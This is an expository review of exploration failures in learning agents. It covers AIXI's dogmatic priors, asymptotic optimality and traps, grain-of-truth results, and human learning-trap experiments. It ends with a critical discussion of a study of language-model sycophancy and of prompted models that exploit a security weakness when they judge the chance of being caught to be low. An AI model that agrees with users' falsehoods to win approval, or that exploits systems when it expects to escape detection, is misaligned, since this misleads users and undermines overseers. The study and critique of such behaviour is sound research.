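
Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior can give weight to every computable environment and still keep AIXI from ever trying anything new. They start with any computable policy π, any small positive number ε and an ordinary mixture ξ. They then add a modified copy of ξ that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first action that π would not have taken. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, gives the copy a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture the remaining ε/(1 + ε), so every computable environment still has some weight.

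While the agent follows π, the copy and the ordinary mixture give every outcome the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Let V be the average discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that both predict for following π. Departing from π earns nothing under the copy and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π whenever V is greater than ε.

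Suppose a machine has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.2 per press and the right one gives 1. Let π be "always press left" and let ε be 0.1. The agent is 91 percent sure that pressing right would end all rewards, so it values that press at 0.09 at most. As long as the left button's expected average reward under the ordinary mixture is above 0.1, the agent presses left. After a million left presses it is still 91 percent sure, although a single press of the right button would prove the punishing copy false. If the left button's reward fell to 0.05, the agent would have little reward to lose and might try the right button.

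In the bandit, a more patient agent tolerated more failures before it gave up. Patience doesn't help with the two buttons, because the possible punishment would last as long as the possible reward.

The policy π can be arbitrarily bad, provided that it receives some reward. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, and a policy that gets only every third digit right. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy and does worse than someone tossing a coin. They also show that changing the prior in the measure of intelligence can give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum.

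The agent at the two buttons still predicts the results of its own actions very well. Under any such prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. But it may not learn what other actions would have brought, so it can still end up in a self-confirming equilibrium even though its model class contains the truth. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted.

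### Stopping without dogma

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in its class, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. The strong version requires the difference between these values to go to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time.

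An agent can fail to become optimal even without an exaggerated fear of the unknown. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some switching period and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the other 1/2 over all periods, with 1/4 on period 0, 1/12 on period 1, 1/24 on period 2 and so on.

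With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once in period 0 is worth 0.5875, and never trying it is worth 0.5. But after a failed trial in period 100, the agent is 99 percent sure that the switch will never come. If it never comes, another trial would reduce the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.45. Even if every other possibility gave the maximum reward, the trial would be worth only 0.455, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, one failure in period 9 or later is enough to end the trials. If the switch comes after the last trial, the agent receives 0.5 per period forever when it could receive 1.

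Thompson sampling avoids this outcome. In general environments, the agent draws an environment and follows the best policy for it for many periods before drawing again, because some rewards come only after a whole sequence of actions. In the example, after a failure in period 100, the chance of drawing an environment that has already switched climbs towards 1 in 103 as untested periods pass. The agent therefore keeps trying and eventually discovers the switch after it happens. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in a countable class.

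Random trials that become rarer over time are not always enough. Suppose an opportunity appears only in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores with probability 1/t in period t. The expected number of trials that coincide with the opportunity is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, even over infinitely many periods.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) recounts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. For any threshold below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to bring its shortfall permanently under that threshold in every computable environment. The strongest guarantees therefore hold for agents that choose some actions at random.

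| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When it expects the exploration to pay | None that covers all computable environments |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws an environment in which a new policy would be best | Expected shortfall goes to zero |
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a threshold, which falls over time | Average shortfall over time goes to zero |
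| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Shortfall goes to zero, if the agent's horizon is bounded |
| AIQI | At random, in a fixed small share of periods | Shortfall eventually stays below any chosen level, if the agent's class contains the truth about its own returns |

Inq's exploration fades because it has only a finite amount to learn. If its prior has an entropy of 50 bits, it can't expect to gain more than 50 bits of information about which environment it is in, however long it explores. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which introduced Inq, leaves open whether an agent that looks ever further ahead could have the same guarantee.

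### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it can do from its current state. Some actions lead to traps, which are states from which the agent can no longer achieve good outcomes. Once the agent is in a trap, the best policy does no better than any other, so the agent counts as optimal.

No agent can be sure of avoiding traps. Suppose the first action opens one of two doors, and one door leads to a reward of 1 forever while the other leads to 0 forever. If nothing indicates which is which, every policy has at least an even chance of getting 0 forever under one of the two arrangements. The Thompson sampler's total shortfall is therefore guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of periods only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Much research on learning agents assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI would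 become optimal if it considered only fully observable environments of this kind and looked ever further ahead. With a fixed discount factor, it could still abandon a good option, as in the bandit.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or "incapacitated" by its exploration, assuming the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. For any given event, such an agent will, with probability one, either make it happen or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, losing that ability is what they call being incapacitated.

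The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tried some dangerous manoeuvre only ten times, despite endless opportunities to try it again. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the eleventh attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same history in both environments, so it would never make the eleventh attempt in either. It would therefore miss the maximum reward in the second environment and fail to be asymptotically optimal. To avoid this, it must keep repeating the manoeuvre forever. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

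The dogmatic agent gives great weight to the possibility that an untried action leads to permanent punishment, while an asymptotically optimal agent has to allow that one more attempt might lead to permanent reward. Since the agent's record can't rule out either possibility, whether it experiments depends on its prior or on a rule that overrides the prior. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI seems reasonable when it judges that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

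Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more often it defers. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but someone has to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. The proof also assumes that Mentee's horizon is bounded and that the class of policies it considers includes the mentor's. In a simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor, so it may never try a better action that the mentor never takes.

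### When the environment contains similar agents

AIXI's class contains the true environment only if that environment is computable. AIXI is not computable, so if two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment outside its class. Using computable agents instead doesn't solve the problem. Sterkenburg recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each next digit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never learns the sequence.

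Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a set period or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. For any belief about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of them is a best response. John Nachbar and others proved that several natural requirements conflict for much larger classes.

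In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution based on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also uses the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be heads or tails, then prints whichever the oracle's answer rates less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the two are equally likely. If it gives each answer half the time, the program is equally likely to print heads or tails, so the random answers are allowed.

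Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it with a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close its approximation is. Nachbar's result requires every randomised strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that chooses only actions the randomised one might choose. The result does not apply here because some randomised strategies in this class have no such counterpart.

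A grain of truth does not guarantee exploration. Wyeth and colleagues prove that ordinary Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium if they know the game and see every move. Players who don't know the game may consider exploring it too dangerous, so the convergence proof for unknown games uses Thompson samplers. Each sampler becomes increasingly likely to play close to a best response.

Wyeth and colleagues question their own assumption that all players consult the same oracle. They find it hard to justify for people in general, though perhaps less so for members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the returns to its own actions without modelling the environment. Those returns depend on its future behaviour, so its class must still contain a correct prediction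 of itself, and Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to ensure this.

### Are some priors more natural than others?

One reply to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, because it corresponds to a strange universal machine. The machine determines the programming language, and so the length of each program. For prediction, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that even for a trained approximation, changing the machine affects the error bounds only by constants, though these grow exponentially with the difference between the machines. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine, after which the exact choice would matter little. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that priors from different machines converge with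 more data, but argues that these priors are not computable and that giving up convergence would make the choice of language matter again. An agent that acts has the further problem that it may never collect the data needed for the priors to converge.

Nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Hutter suggested requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculated that, for the dogmatic prior, translating in one direction takes at most 4 bits when ε is 0.1, while the other direction takes a fixed number of bits plus the length of a description of π and ε. A limit on length would therefore exclude dogmatism about complicated policies, but perhaps not about simple ones such as "always press left". It would also leave open which reference machine to use.

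In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by letting universal machines emulate one another at random. If unnatural machines are hard to emulate, the process should rarely visit them, and the long-run share of time it spent on each machine would measure how natural that machine is. But Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all machines, and argued that other attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. Restricting the process to certain subsets of machines may remove some of this dependence. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) instead spread belief over all universal machines, which requires choosing a weight for each machine, and found that this produces exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

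A natural prior could protect AIXI from the punishing copy, but would not make it strongly asymptotically optimal. Apart from how it breaks ties, AIXI is deterministic under every prior, so Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still applies.

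## Experiments and field studies

Psychologists and economists have looked for these failures in people, and more recently computer scientists have done so in language models. Researchers usually see only what a learner does, so they infer the kind of mistake from what corrects it. If seeing the results of an untried action is enough to correct the mistake, the truth was probably in the learner's model class. If the learner already had the evidence and still did not change, the misfit was visible but the learner did not examine it.

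### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explored the possibility that learning from experience makes people and organisations behave as if they dislike risk and change. Researchers had usually attributed this behaviour, which is often observed, to character. Denrell and March named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one.

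Suppose one option pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, another pays −8 or 10 with equal probability, and doing nothing pays 0. Both options pay 1 on average. Learners who drop an option as soon as its average payoff so far is negative will never drop the first option, but half of them will drop the second after a single trial, and more will drop it later. An observer would conclude that these learners dislike risk, although their rule depends only on the average payoff.

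The effect is simple in theory, but *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) notes that experimenters have had surprising difficulty producing it in the laboratory with a single option whose payoffs vary by chance. One likely reason is that people value information. In the paper's own experiment, players who could learn only from the options they chose at first tried more options than players who saw every result.

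### A false rule about bees

In that experiment, the results involved no chance. Players visited beehives, saw a bee from each, and decided whether to harvest the honey. The bees had four features, each with two versions (such as stripes or spots, and two legs or six), which made 16 varieties. Only two features determined whether a bee was dangerous. Suppose striped bees with six legs sting and all others are friendly. After one sting, a player may decide that all striped bees are dangerous and avoid them. This rule is right about every bee the player still approaches, so the player never sees evidence against it, but misses the honey from four of the twelve friendly varieties.

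Rich and Gureckis recruited 101 people online and showed each of them 64 hives. Honey earned a player 2 cents and a sting cost 10. Some players learned about a hive only by harvesting there, while others also learned what they would have found at the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, players who had learned only by harvesting chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for the others. The harvest-only group also stuck more closely to a rule about a single feature and estimated that 36 percent of hives were dangerous, when the true figure was 25 percent. The main weakness is that the better-informed players did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of them harvested almost everywhere.

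Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with ALCOVE, a model of human category learning in which attention shifts towards the features that have best predicted results so far. The simulated learners stayed stuck only if both their attention shifted and their feedback depended on their choices. When they received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected hives, they did not get stuck, so the problem was not a shortage of data.

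Narrow attention also makes the false rule hard to correct through trial and error. Half of the striped bees are friendly and half sting, so a player who harvests from them at random loses an average of 4 cents per hive. If the player looks only at the stripes, a few more visits will seem to confirm that striped bees should be avoided. To discover the mistake, the player has to notice the legs as well.

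Rich and Gureckis found the trap again in a larger set of experiments, described in *The limits of learning* (2018). *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of the players who learned only by harvesting found the two-feature rule, while most of those who saw every result did. De Leeuw and colleagues replicated the finding in 2021, as did Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023. In the 2023 replication, the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations in how closely they followed a one-feature rule, compared with 0.60 in the experiment by Rich and Gureckis.

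Most people find the true rule when they see all the results, so it must be in their model class, the set of rules they consider. Most trapped players therefore seem to have the right class but a wrong belief about which rule is true. Some may never consider a rule with two features, though their choices look the same as those of the other trapped players. Their model class is wrong but exactly fits the results their own choices produce.

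A rational player might also stop exploring, but only if nearly certain that the untried bees would sting. In the version Li and colleagues used, honey is worth 1 point, a sting costs 3, and each combination of the two important features appears 32 times in 128 trials. At the start, testing a doubtful combination risks 3 points for a possible gain of 32, so the test is worthwhile if the combination has more than a 3/35 chance, or about 9 percent, of being friendly. One or two stings are unlikely to justify so much confidence about bees the player has never tried.

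### What frees people from the false rule

*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, describes several changes that Rich and Gureckis tried in 2018 and expected to help. The two researchers gave each bee unique features so that players would see it as an individual, added randomness to the results, and hid some features. None of these changes worked reliably. Either as many players fell into the trap as before, or learning became so much harder that some players identified no useful feature.

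Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs. In their first experiment, with 215 people recruited online, some players met the usual bees, while for others one combination of features earned 3 points and all the rest lost players 1. Among players who learned only from the bees they approached, 39 percent of those with the usual payoffs followed a one-feature rule in the final test. With the reversed payoffs, the odds of following the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule were more than eight times as high.

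Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. But reversing the payoffs also changes where the false rule makes its mistakes. With the usual payoffs, a player who follows the false rule avoids four friendly varieties and never sees the error. With the reversed payoffs, the player approaches eight varieties, of which four bring a gain and four a loss, so half of the results contradict the rule. In both versions the false rule earns 8 points per 16 bees and the true rule earns 12, so the same amount is at stake. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from attention and how much from the extra evidence against the false rule.

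In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tested whether watching somebody else would help learners discover their error. After an initial round of learning, 56 of the 174 people in their first experiment were using a false one-feature rule. About half of the 56 then watched a fictitious player who followed the correct two-feature rule. They saw which bees the player approached but not the outcomes, and they knew that the choices might not be good. Nearly 40 percent of them went on to find the two-feature rule. Among those who instead watched somebody use the same false rule as their own, 93 percent kept it.

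People who already knew the true rule all kept using it after watching somebody use a one-feature rule. In a second experiment, some trapped people escaped after watching a player who used a different wrong rule, so they cannot simply have copied what they saw. The other player's choices probably led them to try bees they had been avoiding. The samples are small, though, and 40 percent of half of 56 people is only about 11.

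Liu (2025) notes that people in the trap often also overlook later changes in the rewards. *The role of attentional processes* tracked eye movements in two experiments with 324 participants and also found that many settled on one feature and missed rewards.

### Children and adults

Young children fall into this trap less often. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, replaced the bees with wooden blocks that differed in pattern and colour. Players who placed a block on a machine gained one sticker if it was one of three kinds and lost two if it was the fourth. In the main comparison, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults each saw 16 blocks. The adults played for virtual stars worth 2 cents each instead of stickers. On the first four trials, players also guessed whether the block would bring a reward.

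| Age | Share of rewarding blocks tried | Chance of trying a block they expected to be costly | Average stickers or stars at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

The children's guesses did not differ detectably from the adults', but the children were much more willing to try a block when they expected a loss from it. The odds of learning the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for the youngest children as for adults. Once Liquin and Gopnik controlled for how many blocks a player had tried, age made no further detectable difference.

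The youngest children learned more but earned fewer stars. With only 16 trials, there was little time to benefit from a discovery. In the first round, a player who tried a doubtful kind of block could lose two stars or gain four in total, one then and one in each of the three later rounds. It was worth trying if the chance of a reward was above one third, so an adult who thought a loss somewhat more likely than a reward should still have tried it. By the last round, the chance had to be above two thirds. Players gave yes-or-no guesses rather than probabilities, so it is unclear how many adults stopped too early.

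In a further study by Liquin and Gopnik, adults who saw the kind of evidence that children generate learned like children, and children who saw adult evidence learned like adults. This supports the view that the adults had the right class but lacked the data, although Hayes and colleagues point out that everyone in this study also received hints about the rule. The main comparison also has a weakness, because the adults took part online while the children played in museums with an experimenter, who sorted the blocks they had tried into two groups to help them remember.

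### A strike that forced commuters to explore

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see what people would have learned from options they avoided. A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 made this possible by closing many stations for two days while leaving others open. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to compare commuters whose usual journey the strike disrupted with commuters who could travel as before. About 5 percent of the disrupted commuters kept a new route after the strike.

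These commuters had made the same journey many times but had apparently never found the route they came to prefer. The effect was stronger where the Underground map, which is not drawn to scale, distorts distances more. Most commuters presumably knew that other routes existed but misjudged how long they took, which would make this another case of a wrong belief within the right class of models.

The 5 percent does not by itself show that commuters had searched too little, since even the optimal plan in a bandit problem sometimes abandons the best option. Whether they had depends on how much time they would lose by trying another route. Suppose a better route saves two minutes, a commuter will make 400 more journeys, and an unsuccessful trial takes ten minutes longer than usual. With a 5 percent chance of success, a trial saves 0.05 × 2 × 400 = 40 minutes on average and loses less than ten.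 Larcom and colleagues similarly conclude that the losses from searching are unlikely to explain the commuters' behaviour, and that people experiment too little in normal times.

The data leave some room for doubt, because the cards record where a passenger enters and leaves the network but not how crowded or pleasant the journey was. The records also cover only a short period after the strike, so some of the commuters who changed routes may later have gone back. 95 percent did not keep a new route, so for most of them the strike either confirmed their earlier choice or did not reveal a better one.

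### Evidence in plain view

Seaweed farmers in Indonesia tie cuttings, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest several times a year. Because the pods vary in size, a farmer's own plot contains evidence about which size grows best, even if the farmer never experiments. Yet when Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed farmers for *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), most could not say how large their pods were, though they knew about other aspects of their method, such as the spacing between pods.

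The researchers then ran trials with different pod sizes on farmers' own plots. The results suggested that many farmers could earn more by changing the size. Farmers who had taken part and could see the results changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary showing how yield depended on pod size.

This is the clearest field example of a visible misfit that nobody examines. Like the baker who never records the weather, the farmers had a model in which pod size did not matter, so they had no reason to look at it. The main weakness is that the summary told them which size had done best, as well as directing their attention to size, and it came from outside researchers, so some farmers may have followed what they took to be expert advice.

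Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) removed the need to choose what to record in *Mental Models and Learning*, a laboratory study of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging new evidence. Participants learned that 15 percent of projects succeed and that a test gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. They then had to state the chance of success after each verdict. After a positive one, the correct answer is

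(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12/0.29, or about 41 percent

Many people answer 80 percent. After each of 200 rounds, the participants learned whether the project had succeeded, regardless of their answer. Their answers improved somewhat, but many remained far too high.

The feedback contained ample evidence against the answer of 80 percent. About 58 of the 200 verdicts would be positive, and about 24 of those projects would succeed, whereas a person who believed that answer would expect 46 successes. A typical full record would be about a billion times as probable under the correct answer as under that belief. Another group, who did not know the base rate or the test's accuracy and could learn only from results, ended closer to the correct answer. Esponda and colleagues conclude that people with a wrong model were confident in their first answer and therefore paid less attention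 to the feedback. The small stakes of a laboratory task may also have discouraged careful counting.

People may also hold a wrong model without fully acting on it. Lanzani discusses a 2020 study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40 percent of people held beliefs that matched a simple rule treating a complicated tax schedule as a straight line. 20 percent fewer acted on the rule. Lanzani's theory predicts such a gap, because people who suspect their model is wrong should rely on it less. But the study compares beliefs with choices at one time and does not show that past failures of the model caused people to doubt it.

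### Language models that agree with the user

Language models sometimes agree with a user who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers commonly train these models with human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy persists because the model has a misspecified picture of what earns approval. They apply Berk–Nash rationalizability, which repeatedly eliminates actions that no belief fitted to the remaining data can justify.

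In their theory, an agent answers a mistaken user by agreeing or by correcting the mistake. Agreement wins approval with probability p, and correction with probability q. The agent assumes that these probabilities add up to one: if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction does so with probability 1 − θ. If the agent agrees in a share s of cases, its best-fitting value is

θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

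It agrees if θ is above one half and corrects if θ is below.

Suppose an agent assumes that users approve of agreements with probability θ and corrections with probability 1 − θ, when they actually approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects estimates θ at 0.1 and keeps correcting. Either habit can last, and the wrong model exactly fits the approval rate the agent observes. If the approval rates are instead 20 and 40 percent, whichever action the agent has been taking looks worse than the other, so it cannot settle on either. It then observes both rates, and the misfit is visible because no value of θ matches both.

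To test this, Xu and colleagues used six models from four developers, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. They instructed each model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check its history for what earned a reward. The model then answered 50 questions from users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. After each answer it received a score of 0 or 1, and its prompt contained the ten most recent answers and scores. Xu and colleagues ran 100 combinations of approval rates ten times each.

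| Approval rates | Prediction for the misspecified agent | Choice of an agent that knows both rates | What the six models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only correction above one half | Always corrects | Corrects | Almost always corrected |
| Only agreement above one half | Always agrees | Agrees | Almost always agreed |
| Both above one half | Either habit can last | Takes the action with more approval | Varied widely, and often stayed with agreement |
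| Both below one half | Alternates | Takes the action with more approval | Switched more often than elsewhere |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as strong support for their theory, and conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. In their theory, an agent is sure to become honest only if correction wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time.

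### Are these models the learners in the theory?

The predictions differ from those for a well-informed agent only when both rates are on the same side of one half. The variation there is weaker evidence than it seems, because when both rates are high, agreement earns more in some combinations and correction in others, so even an agent that knew both rates would vary its choice. A model's behavior supports the theory only if it keeps agreeing where correction earns more. Xu and colleagues report that models often got locked in to agreement, but this could also happen to an agent with the right class. After ten agreements in a row, the prompt contains no corrections, so the agent can't learn from it that they do better.

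Frequent switching has a similarly simple explanation. An agent that has no model, and just repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure, would also switch most when both approval rates are low. It switches after about 69 percent of its answers when the rates are 20 and 40 percent, but after only 16 percent when they are 60 and 90 percent.

A longer history could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the prompt listed 90 agreements, of which users approved 54, and ten corrections, of which they approved nine. An agent with the misspecified class would count the 54 approved agreements and the one rejected correction as evidence for agreement, estimate θ at 0.55 and keep agreeing. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately would get 60 percent for agreement and 90 percent for correction, and would start correcting. Experimenters could also ask the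 models to estimate each answer's chance of approval and check whether the two probabilities sum to one. Xu and colleagues attributed the misspecified belief to the models' earlier training but did not measure it in this way.

Their other experiment concerns deception. A model can report a security weakness for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the system catches it. Exploiting pays more on average if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. According to the theory, an agent that considers only risks below this threshold always exploits, and one that considers only higher risks always reports. An agent that considers both can keep reporting, because it learns nothing about the risk if it never exploits.

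Xu and colleagues used prompts to create these three agents and varied the true risk of being caught from 0 to 100 percent. The overconfident agent exploited almost every time, even when the system was certain to catch it, while the pessimistic agent almost never did, even when there was no risk. The agent with the wider range exploited less as the risk rose, but often kept exploiting to some extent above 45 percent.

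The extreme results came largely from the prompts. The overconfident agent's prompt said that the risk was below 10 percent and that the agent rarely updated this belief, even after failures, so the model was following its prompt when it kept exploiting. The belief also clearly fit the evidence poorly, since it implied a probability of at most 10 percent for each capture. If capture is certain, two captures in a row are at least 100 times as likely under the true model as under the agent's belief. Ba's agent, with a threshold of 20, would by then have switched to the true model if it had that model in reserve. The experiment shows that a prompt can make language models ignore such evidence, but not that they develop the same rigidity in training.

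The learning in the experiments also differs from the learning in the theory. The theory is meant to explain habits that form while developers train a model, but in the experiments the models' parameters never changed, and all learning took place within the prompt. Xu and colleagues justify this with research in which learning from examples in a prompt resembles Bayesian updating. But the theorem about long-run behaviour requires a record that keeps growing, and the prompt held only ten results, so each new one replaced an old one. Ten reports after the agent with the wider range was caught, its prompt no longer contained any record of that, which may explain why it never stopped exploiting completely.

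Xu and colleagues call the failures they study "structural necessities". Their theorems show that an agent with one of these restricted classes can or must behave as they describe if it learns and chooses as the theory assumes. The experiments do not show that language models have those classes. The paper also extends the sycophancy result to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, by replacing agreement with fluency and correction with accuracy. The mathematics is unchanged, but the experiments tested only agreement with mistaken users and the security game.

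One proposed remedy is to build models that cannot form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions, for instance by preventing one component from estimating a low risk of detection. The pessimistic agent is only a partial test of this idea, because it behaved safely only when its prompt told it to expect a risk above 90 percent. With a different prompt, the same model exploited almost every time.
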